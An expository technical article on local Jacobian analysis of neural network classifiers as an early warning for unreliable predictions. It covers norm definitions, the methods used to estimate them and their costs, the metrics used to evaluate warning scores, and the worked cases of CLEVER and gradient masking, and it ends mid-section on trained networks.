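# Local Jacobian Analysis as an Early Warning for Unreliable Model Predictions

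## What is a model's Jacobian, and why might it warn of a bad prediction?

The Jacobian of a machine learning model at a particular input is the matrix of partial derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. Local Jacobian analysis means computing this matrix, or a number that summarizes it, for one input at a time. Researchers have used such numbers to study why some neural networks perform better than others on new data, and to train networks to be less sensitive to noise. A large Jacobian might also warn that a prediction is unreliable.

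A warning is useful when someone must decide whether to act on a model's answer before knowing if it is correct. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the examples of a radiology triage tool and an inspection camera, where this decision has to be made for each image. Accuracy on a test set doesn't help much, because it is an average. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, we can expect about five mistakes in today's hundred scans, but we can't tell from that figure which scans they are. A warning is "early" if it comes before the outcome is known. Whoever gets it can hand the case to a human expert, run a stronger model or collect more data, the options that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists for a model that abstains.

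### From raw scores to a label

A classifier turns an input $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks the first class, and 0.67 is its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual confidence score. MSP requires no computation beyond the prediction itself, so it is the baseline that any other warning score has to beat.

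The margin is the highest logit minus the second-highest, here $2 - 1 = 1$. It is zero at inputs where two classes tie for the highest logit. These inputs form the decision boundary, and the predicted class changes as an input crosses it.

### The matrix and its size

For a model $f$ with $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the Jacobian has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, with entries

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

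A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a ten-class classifier of such images has a Jacobian of 10 by 3,072. (Weight gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust a model, are a different thing. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves.)

The matrix is useful because of linearization, which replaces the model near $x$ by a straight-line approximation:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

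*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, a paper on training more stable networks, starts from this expansion and concludes that the larger the entries of $J$, the less stable the prediction. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) point out that a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, is linear within each of many small regions of input space. For such a network, the approximation is exact as long as the step $\delta$ stays within the region where it starts.

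Take a model with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that at some input

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 along the first input moves the output by 0.3, while the same step along the second moves it by only 0.05. The stretching factors, 3 and 0.5, are the singular values of $J$. The directions that $J$ stretches by these factors are called the principal directions, and in this example they are the input axes. In an image classifier, each principal direction is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

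Two numbers are in common use for the overall size of the matrix. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so $\|J\|_2 = 3$, and it gives the worst case. The Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of squared entries, which equals the root of the sum of squared singular values:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 3.04$$

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ describes the average case. Novak and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is small Gaussian noise with variance $\varepsilon$ in each input, the expected squared change in the output is about $\varepsilon \|J\|_F^2$. For the small matrix above, a step of length 0.1 in a random direction changes the output by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.22, and by at most 0.3.

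That difference hardly matters with two inputs, but it matters a lot with 3,072. A random step then has only about 1/55 of its length along any one direction, so ordinary noise almost never moves the input far in the worst direction. An attacker who can choose the step will pick that direction. The spectral norm is therefore the natural measure for deliberate attacks, and the Frobenius norm for accidental noise.

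Both norms describe a single point. The local Lipschitz constant covers a neighbourhood. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which presents a method for bounding it, uses a ball $B(x, r)$ of radius $r$ around the input. The constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change for any two points in the ball:

$$L(x, r) = \sup_{u \neq v \,\in\, B(x,r)} \frac{\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2}{\|u - v\|_2}$$

For a smooth model, this equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the ball. The terminology is inconsistent. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gives the same name to the limit as the ball shrinks to a point, which is the Jacobian's spectral norm at $x$. *ExLipBaB* (2026) also warns against confusing the term with "local Lipschitz continuity", which is a property of functions.

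A model's Jacobian can be small at one point and much larger a short distance away. For example, the one-input function $1/(1 + e^{-20t})$ is a steep S-curve. It looks almost flat at $t = -0.5$, where its slope is about 0.001, but its slope at $t = 0$ is 5.

### Logits or probabilities?

"The model's Jacobian" is ambiguous for a classifier, because the outputs could be the logits or the probabilities. Write $J_z$ for the first matrix and $J_p$ for the second. The chain rule links them:

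$$J_p = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J_z$$

The factor in brackets is the Jacobian of softmax. Its diagonal entries are $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and its off-diagonal entries are $-p_i p_j$, so it shrinks to zero as one probability nears 1. With two classes, its spectral norm is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when the classes tie, about 0.02 when the top class has 99%, and 0.0002 when it has 99.99%. Nair proved that the norm never exceeds 1/2 for any number of classes, whereas many earlier papers had assumed a limit of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the same constant in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

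A very confident prediction will usually have a small $J_p$ even if its $J_z$ is fairly large, so a warning score built on $J_p$ partly repeats the information in the confidence score.

$J_z$ has a different defect. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so an input direction that lifts all the logits together inflates $J_z$ without any effect on the prediction. (The softmax factor removes such a shift, since each of its rows sums to zero.)

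Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out a case in which the two matrices behave quite differently. Their data are two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. For the ideal classifier under cross-entropy, the standard training loss, $J_z$ is the same at every input. The single probability that this two-class model outputs has a derivative of size

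$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

where $r$ is the distance from the decision boundary and $\alpha$ is the distance between the cloud centres divided by the variance. With $\alpha = 4$ that is 1 on the boundary and 0.07 one unit away. An alarm on the probability would single out the borderline inputs, while an alarm on the logits would give every input the same score. If squared error on signed targets replaces cross-entropy, the logit derivative peaks at the boundary as well. So a Jacobian norm means little until one knows which output it refers to and, for logits, how the model learned. Novak and colleagues chose the probabilities, after finding that the logit version predicted test performance less well.

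### Unstable, uncertain, unfamiliar, wrong

Suppose a scan and a slightly noisier copy of it show the same disease, but the model labels them differently. At least one label must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true diagnosis. A large Jacobian, which means the model's output changes steeply around an input, suggests that such a pair may lie nearby.

The argument is decent but has limits. It assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Novak and colleagues think this is reasonable for natural images but caution against applying it to tasks such as weather forecasting. The argument also shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the input, so the model may still be right about the input itself. Finally, a small Jacobian doesn't show that a prediction is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer for all nearby inputs.

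It helps to keep four properties apart, because people often treat them as one.

| Property | Meaning | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | A small change to the input alters the answer | The model and the input |
| Uncertain | The model spreads its probability over several answers | The model's output |
| Unfamiliar | The input comes from a source unlike the training data | Some record of the training data |
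| Wrong | The answer differs from the truth | The truth |

The Jacobian is directly relevant only to the first row. Its usefulness as a warning depends on how often unstable predictions are also wrong.

Kalita and Singh report a clear case of predictions that are stable but wrong. They tested stability by applying six mild edits to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and counting how often the label stayed the same. This is a cruder test than a derivative, but it is meant to measure the same property. One of their classifiers sorted retinal scans into four classes with 63% accuracy, and its labels stayed the same after 91% of the edits. The rotation left these tiny images unchanged, so the figure for the other five edits is nearer 90%. The classifier found only 12% of the scans that showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels for those scans were as stable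 as its other labels. Part of the trouble was that drusen made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images, a mismatch that small changes to the input could hardly have exposed. Correcting for those frequencies raised drusen recall from 14% to 53% across the models they trained on these scans.

An unstable prediction can still be right. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the language model Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to a multiple-choice problem about a complex number. When given the same problem in seven other forms, such as a dialogue, a table of options and a Chinese translation, it answered E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer to the other two. A check that rejected unstable answers would have rejected the correct original answer. The Jacobian doesn't apply directly to this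 example, because rewording a problem is a jump between texts rather than a tiny step.

A model can also be uncertain but stable. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of an image classifier for only 50 steps. With ten classes to choose from, its average confidence was just 0.255, but it was right 79% of the time and kept the same label under 91% of the edits.

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input does not always make a model uncertain either. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must give a horse one of those labels, and may do so with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many OOD detectors test whether an input produces unusual internal features or a low-confidence prediction, rather than whether it came from a different source from the training data.

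### How to judge a warning score

A warning score $s(x)$, such as a Jacobian norm or one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), should be higher for worse predictions. To test a score, researchers compute it on labeled examples without using the labels, then check how well it identifies the model's errors.

Say a model makes five predictions. The three right ones score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the two wrong ones score 0.5 and 1.3.

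The most common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong prediction scores higher than a random right one. Here the wrong prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An operator has to set a threshold, so the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate is more useful. Catching both errors in the example means raising an alarm at 0.5 and above, which also flags one of the three right answers, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Published figures usually fix detection at 95%, but what counts as a detection can vary. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) counts familiar inputs as the positives, so its 95% is the share of familiar inputs that pass, and its "false positives" are the unfamiliar inputs that also pass.

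The third measure is the error among accepted predictions. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, defines coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on those predictions. In the example, accepting the three predictions with the lowest scores gives 60% coverage and an error rate of one in three, while accepting only the lowest two gives 40% coverage and no errors. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and many papers report the area under it (lower is better).

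That area depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the area for MSP was 0.004 on a set of everyday photographs and 0.174 on the retinal scans, but the models were also right about 95% of the time on the photographs and 63% on the scans. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) adds that a few very confident errors can dominate the area, and proposes a replacement that weights errors more evenly.

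The AUROC has the opposite limitation, since it doesn't reflect how rare errors are. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, 2% of which are wrong, and a score flags 95% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions. It then flags 190 of the 200 errors along with 1,960 correct predictions, so only about one in eleven flagged predictions is wrong.

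## How is local sensitivity measured for a single input, and what does it cost?

Software for training neural networks can compute derivatives automatically. It records each step of a forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output, and then applies the chain rule to those steps. It can do so in either direction:

- A backward pass starts from a vector $u$ with one number per output and returns $J^\top u$, a vector-Jacobian product.
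- A forward-mode pass starts from a vector $v$ with one number per input and returns $Jv$, a Jacobian-vector product.

Each costs roughly as much as running the model once more, and neither needs the whole matrix.

### The whole matrix

If $u$ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the backward pass returns one row of $J$. The full Jacobian therefore takes a single forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output. A ten-class classifier needs ten backward passes, and a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, needs 1,000.

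With ten classes, this calculation is fast and exact. The singular values of $J$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$, which is only a 10 by 10 matrix, so both norms take little extra computation. With 1,000 classes and the usual 150,528 input values per ImageNet image, $J$ has about 150 million entries and takes up about 600 megabytes for each image.

### The Frobenius norm from random projections

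*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* avoids the full matrix by using an identity. If $v$ is a random vector of length 1 with $C$ entries, one per class, then

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$$

This is a form of the Hutchinson estimator, a general way to estimate the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries from random products. Here the matrix is $JJ^\top$, whose diagonal sums to $\|J\|_F^2$. The algorithm is short:

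1. Run the model on $x$ to get the logits $z$.
2. Draw $C$ numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by their overall length to get $v$.
3. Run one backward pass from the single number $v \cdot z$. The result is $v^\top J$.
4. Record $C\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $n$ times, average the results and take the square root.

(One displayed formula in the paper leaves out the factor $C$, though its algorithm includes it. Anyone who copies the formula will get a squared norm ten times too small for ten classes.)

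The paper used the estimate as a training penalty, and a single projection per image gave nearly the same model as the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on a small digit classifier, and about twice as long in the worst case observed. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had also found that replacing the full norm with a random projection did not reduce accuracy.

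A warning score needs more projections than that. In training, the errors average out over a batch of 100 images, but a score for one input has nothing else to average over. The noise is worst when $J$ has only one non-zero singular value. The standard deviation of a one-projection estimate of $\|J\|_F^2$, as a fraction of the true value, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}}$$

or 122% for ten classes and 141% for 1,000. It falls with the square root of $n$, so ten projections still leave 39% and 45%. This worst case may not be far-fetched. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove that when the training data are sparse in a sense they define, the classifier that minimizes the training loss under a size limit has exactly such a Jacobian at each training input.

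### The largest singular value from power iteration

Multiplying a vector by $J$ and then by $J^\top$ stretches its component along the most sensitive direction more than any other. After enough rounds, only that component matters. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives the steps:

1. Start from a random vector $u$ of length 1, with one entry per output.
2. Compute $J^\top u$ with a backward pass and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $v$.
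3. Compute $Jv$ with a forward-mode pass. Its length, $s$, is the current estimate of the largest singular value. Rescale $Jv$ to length 1 to get the new $u$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $s$ stops changing.

For the matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5 from the previous section, the starting vector $u = (0.71, 0.71)$ gives an estimate of 2.96 after one round and 3.00 after two. The estimate never exceeds the true value, because a matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value.

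Each round multiplies the unwanted component by the squared ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If that ratio is 0.95, 36% of the component remains after ten rounds, so the direction $v$ may still be inaccurate. The error in $s$ is smaller, because a mix of two directions with stretching factors of 0.95 and 1 gives a value at most 5% too low. This method works best when the Jacobian has one dominant singular value, which is the worst case for random projections.

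*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) used ten rounds and a tolerance of 0.001 on a network that applies the same computation repeatedly. Of 1,100 measurements, 98.6% met the tolerance. Meeting it shows that the estimate had stopped changing, which is slightly weaker than showing that it was correct. *Adversarial Estimation of Topological Dimension with Harmonic Score Maps* (2023) used only five rounds and replaced the forward-mode pass with a finite difference.

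### Finite differences, which need no gradients

The simplest method is to add noise and see how much the output moves. Let $w_k$ be a vector of standard normal noise with one entry per input, and $h$ a small step size. Then

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\|f(x + h\,w_k) - f(x)\|_2^2}{h^2}$$

This takes $n + 1$ forward passes and needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on a model behind a web service if the service returns scores and not only a label.

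Choosing $h$ is difficult. If it is too small, rounding error hides the change in the output. Near a value of 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deployed models, the gap is about 0.06. A logit that should rise by 0.01 will then either not change or rise by about six times as much as it should.

If $h$ is large, the method measures an average slope over a distance instead of a derivative. The steep S-curve from the previous section has a slope of 0.001 at $t = -0.5$, but a step of 0.5 towards the rise gives an average slope of 1. For a warning, the larger step may well be better if it matches the size of the disturbances expected in use. Noise adds up over many inputs, so a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,072 pixel values makes a step about 0.55 long.

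### Comparing the costs

The table counts the approximate number of model runs per input, treating every kind of pass as one run.

| Method | Result | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | Both norms, exact | 11 | 1,001 |
| Random projections, 10 draws | Frobenius norm, noisy | 11 | 11 |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | Largest singular value, from below | 21 | 21 |
| Finite differences, 10 noisy copies | Frobenius norm, noisy and dependent on step size | 11 | 11 |

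With ten classes, computing the exact matrix takes no more computation than ten random projections, so there is little reason to approximate it. With 1,000 classes, the exact matrix takes about 50 to 90 times as much computation as the approximate methods. Another shortcut is to compute only the rows for the few most likely classes. One backward pass from the gap between the top two logits gives the gradient of the margin, which is used to estimate the robust radius.

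These runs are independent in every method except power iteration, so a graphics processor can do many at once. This can make the delay much shorter than doing them one at a time.

### From one point to a neighbourhood

A local Lipschitz constant is much harder to compute than any of these numbers, because it has to hold throughout a ball around $x$. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Practical methods instead give estimates below the true constant or upper bounds on it.

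Computing the gradient norm at many random points in the ball and keeping the largest gives a lower bound on the true maximum, because the sample may miss the steepest point. A small steep region is easy to miss when the input has thousands of dimensions. Underestimating the maximum is the dangerous error for a warning system because it makes the model look more stable than it is.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on how much the network can stretch a step, because a ReLU unit has a slope of at most 1 and so adds no stretching. But the layers rarely all stretch the same step by their maximum. For example, if one layer stretches two directions by 3 and 0.5, and the next stretches the same directions by 0.5 and 3, the product of the norms is 9, but the two layers together stretch every direction by only 1.5.

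The product is also the same for every input, which is a worse flaw here because it means the product can't rank today's scans by risk. Rim, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks*, add that removing the ReLU units doesn't change the product either, although sensitivity varies between inputs because of those units.

Bound propagation gives tighter upper bounds that are specific to an input. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) first computes the range of inputs each ReLU unit can receive across the ball. A unit has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. The remaining units could have either slope, so the method carries the interval from 0 to 1 back through the chain rule and bounds the norm of the result. If time allows, branch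 and bound splits an undecided unit into its two cases, bounds each separately, and repeats.

Their tests on handwritten digits show the benefit of the extra time. The bounds are averages over 100 images and use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by the largest change to any one number. RecurJac is an earlier method that uses cruder intervals.

| Method | Fully connected network | Time (s) | Convolutional network | Time (s) |
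|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3,257 | under 0.01 | 80,240 | under 0.01 |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 | 12,515 | 115 |
| Bound propagation | 688 | 5 | 5,473 | 8 |
| With branch and bound | 397 | 52 | 5,459 | 60 |

We don't know how far these figures exceed the exact constants, because the exact solver timed out on both networks. It did finish on a tiny network with 16 inputs, where the exact constant was 12.13, bound propagation gave 12.28 and the layer product gave 24.31. The gap between the two bounds widens quickly with network size. For a six-layer network on small photographs in 200 classes, the layer product was 87 million, while bound propagation gave about 25,000 in 137 seconds. Shi and colleagues say their method still struggles with the deep residual networks used on ImageNet.

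### CLEVER and the problem of masked gradients

The best-known sampling method for large networks is CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to estimate how far an input must move before the model scores another class $j$ above the predicted class. Let $g$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of class $j$. If $g$ can't fall faster than $L$ per unit of distance, then no step shorter than $g(x)/L$ can bring it to zero. For example, if $g(x) = 2$ and $L = 4$, the input is safe up to a distance of 0.5.

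Everything hinges on $L$, the largest gradient norm of $g$ in the ball. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the gradient norm of $g$ at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This curve, which comes from the statistics of extreme values, has a finite upper end.
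4. Use the upper end as $L$, and report $g(x)/L$ or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller.

The fit is meant to extrapolate from the largest sampled values to the true maximum. It matched the data well by a standard statistical test, but its theoretical basis is weak for ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues themselves show that with one hidden layer the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. Sample maxima from such a set concentrate on its largest value and don't approach a smooth distribution.

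The method is also slow. It needs 512,000 gradients per image and target class. This takes about 42 minutes on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card for ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, at the reported 5 seconds per batch of 1,024. The authors found that 50 to 100 batches are usually enough, which take about four to eight minutes.

The researchers checked the scores against the distances at which a strong attack fooled the models. A score above that distance must be wrong. Using Euclidean distance, scores were too high for at most 4% of images on two of the ImageNet networks, but for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was fairly small in those cases.

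Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised a more basic objection. Suppose a fragile network is given a preprocessing step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves almost as before and is just as fragile. But its output now changes only where a pixel jumps between levels, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust. A function with such jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp. The function then satisfies the theory's conditions, and the chance that a sample lands on a ramp can be made arbitrarily small.

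Numerical rounding can have the same effect by accident, for instance when a saturated unit's gradient becomes exactly zero. Goodfellow points out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and in these cases the user gets a good score with no sign that anything failed.

The CLEVER team (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, arguing that their tool is for designers who can see the whole network. It uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and its random sampling helps it escape small flat patches. For a rounding step, the designer can compute gradients as if the step passed its input through unchanged. The team tried this on 100 ImageNet pictures with two such steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 and 0.115, so masking no longer inflated it.

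That handles only masking that the designer knows about, and the estimate still isn't a guarantee. The problem extends beyond CLEVER, because any gradient-based score is zero on a staircase function. Models that run in 8-bit arithmetic contain many such steps, and ordinary code can block gradients too. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* had to remove several gradient-blocking commands to get meaningful Jacobians, then confirmed that the outputs were unchanged. One safeguard that takes little compute is to compare the gradient-based score with a finite difference at a realistic step size. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a metric that would expose it without a custom-built attack.

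Bounds that hold at every point in the ball have replaced CLEVER where a guarantee is needed. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* is a recent example for feedforward networks. It narrows the possible slopes of each unit layer by layer, so the computation it needs grows only linearly with depth. The paper recommends its fastest variant, which uses closed-form formulas, for live use. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the Jacobian norm at the centre. No method of this kind yet covers the largest models, so the realistic option for them is still to compute the Jacobian norm at the input itself, which guarantees nothing about nearby points.

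### Units, norms and kinks

Even an exact Jacobian norm depends on choices unrelated to the model's reliability. The digit classifier in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* had an average Frobenius norm of 32.9 when trained without any penalty. That figure is for standardized pixels, which were divided by 0.3081. The same network has a norm of 107 for raw pixels between 0 and 1, and 0.42 for pixels between 0 and 255. Training with the Jacobian penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at 99%. An alarm threshold chosen for one model therefore can't be reused for another.

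Rescaling all features by the same factor doesn't change how cases rank by sensitivity, but rescaling them separately can. Suppose a model takes a patient's age in years and a dose in milligrams. Its output has slopes of 1 per year and 0.001 per milligram for patient A, and 0.5 and 0.01 for patient B, so A looks twice as sensitive. With the dose in grams, the slopes become 1 and 1 for A, and 0.5 and 10 for B, so B looks far more sensitive. The sensible remedy is to choose units in which a change of 1 is about equally plausible for every feature, such as the measurement error of each feature's instrument.

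Another remedy is to measure relative changes. Rim and colleagues studied a network that forecasts tsunami waves from satellite positioning data. They call the network unstable at an input if changing that input by 0.5% can change the forecast by more than 10%. They use 0.5% because real measurements contain at least that much noise. For small changes, this amounts to checking whether $\|J\|_2\,\|x\|_2 / \|f(x)\|_2$ exceeds 20.

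An, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly rescale a finite-step measure in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*. They study models that predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. They feed in a clean and a visually altered version of the same scene, then divide the distance between the two predictions by the amount of motion typical for that scene. They also check that different scenes still lead to different predictions, because a model that made the same prediction for every scene would look perfectly stable.

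Measured sensitivity also depends on the choice of norm. Changing every pixel of an ImageNet picture by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 3.9 in the Euclidean norm. The choice can also change which inputs rank as more sensitive. When $\ell_\infty$ measures the input change, the matching size for a gradient is the sum of its absolute entries. A gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) is larger than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) by Euclidean length, 1 against 0.8, but smaller by that sum, 1 against 1.6.

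Finally, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundary between regions. It is undefined on the boundary itself, where software assigns it a value. Inputs rarely fall exactly on a boundary, but inputs close to one are a real problem. For example, the function $\max(0,\ 100(t - 0.01))$ has a derivative of zero at $t = 0$, yet its output reaches 1 by $t = 0.02$. A Jacobian computed at $t = 0$ does not detect this increase, while a finite difference with a step of 0.02 does.

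## Is the Jacobian large where the model is wrong?

A classifier's probabilities usually change fastest near its decision boundaries, and many of its mistakes lie there too. A large Jacobian is therefore a reasonable sign that a prediction may be wrong. But a model can also be wrong far from any boundary, where its probabilities hardly change, so a small Jacobian is much weaker evidence that a prediction is right. This is easiest to see in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

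### Two overlapping classes

Take again the two equally common Gaussian classes that Panahi and colleagues analysed. The ideal classifier's log-odds grow in proportion to the distance $r$ from the boundary, counted as negative on one side:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha r$$

Here $p$ is the probability of one of the classes, and $\alpha$ is the distance between the cloud centres divided by the variance. Solving for $p$ gives an S-curve, and the slope of that curve is

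$$\frac{dp}{dr} = \alpha\,p(1-p) = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

The last expression is the Jacobian norm given earlier for this model's single output, so the norm depends only on $\alpha$ and $p$. Panahi and colleagues also proved that at every input the most sensitive direction points straight across the boundary. With $\alpha = 2$, the values are:

| Distance from the boundary | Confidence (MSP) | Jacobian norm | Chance of error |
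|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.005 | 0.25% |

The ideal classifier's probabilities are the true ones, so its chance of error is one minus its confidence. The Jacobian norm falls steadily as the confidence rises from 0.5 to 1. In this model, ranking inputs from highest to lowest norm therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest MSP, and every measure based on ranking, such as the AUROC, is the same for both.

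If the cloud centres are at a distance of 1 on either side of the boundary and each cloud has a variance of 1, then $\alpha = 2$ and the ideal classifier is wrong about 16% of the time. An alarm for norms above 0.21 flags every input within one unit of the boundary. It catches 86% of the errors but also flags 41% of the correct predictions, and only about 28% of the flagged predictions are wrong. The norm's AUROC is 0.80. Where the classes overlap, some misclassified inputs can't be distinguished from correctly classified ones, and the norm already ranks inputs by their true chance of error, so no other score computed from the input could achieve a higher AUROC.

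Panahi and colleagues checked the formula on a network with four hidden units, trained on 20,000 points. The network's average sensitivity peaked at 0.507, compared with the theoretical 0.5, and its accuracy was within 0.03 percentage points of the ideal classifier's. Their proof also covers curved boundaries, as long as the log-odds still grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

The link to confidence is more general than the Gaussian case. For any two-class model with log-odds $z$, the chain rule gives

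$$\|J_p\| = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends only on the confidence, so any information the Jacobian norm adds beyond the confidence must come from $\|\nabla z\|$, the sensitivity of the log-odds. In the Gaussian case, $\|\nabla z\|$ equals $\alpha$ everywhere. In a real network it varies from input to input, and we can't determine from theory alone whether it is larger for wrong predictions.

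### Three or more classes

With three classes, the Jacobian norm and the confidence no longer correspond. Panahi and colleagues studied three Gaussian clouds whose centres form an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two classes, those two each have probability $a$ and the third has probability $1 - 2a$. The spectral norm there is proportional to $a$.

At the centre of the triangle all three classes tie, so $a = 1/3$ and the model is wrong two times out of three. Far out along a boundary, where the third class is very unlikely, $a$ is close to 1/2 and the model is wrong about half the time. But the spectral norm is a third lower at the centre than far out. A monitor based on the spectral norm would therefore rate inputs at the centre as safer than those far out along a boundary, while one based on the MSP would rank them correctly.

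Moving off the boundary can increase the Jacobian norm. Panahi and colleagues proved that this happens wherever $a$ is below about 0.379, so the boundary there is a local minimum of sensitivity. They believe this result is new. In a small trained network, sensitivity dipped at the boundary for $a = 0.35$ and peaked there for $a = 0.40$, as the theorem predicts.

The dip is shallow. For $a = 0.35$, the norm from their formula rises by about 9% and then falls, while the confidence rises from 0.35 to 0.53 over the same short distance.

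The ordering problem grows with the number of classes. If ten equally spaced classes all tie, the spectral norm is only a fifth of its value for a two-way tie. The Frobenius norm falls less, to 60% of its two-way value, because it counts every direction in which the probabilities can move. Real classes are not equally spaced Gaussian clouds, so these ratios won't carry over exactly. Even so, a probability Jacobian responds more strongly to a near-tie between two classes than to uncertainty spread over many.

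### Ridges in trained networks

These proofs concern ideal classifiers. For trained networks we need experiments, and Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, ran some of the most direct ones. They borrowed their measure from chaos theory, where it describes how quickly nearby paths separate. For a network with $L$ hidden layers,

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L}\,\log \sigma_{\max}(x)$$

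where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer. An exponent of 0.2 in a 16-layer network means that the layers together stretch the most sensitive direction about 25 times. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $L$ doesn't change how inputs rank within one network.

The first task had two-dimensional inputs and a circular boundary between two classes. After training, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The ridge was sharpest in deep, narrow networks. It was higher when examples were densely packed, because a network has to change its output within the typical gap between neighbouring examples from opposite classes. So the output may change gradually across a boundary in a thinly sampled region, giving only a weak warning even though the model has less evidence there.

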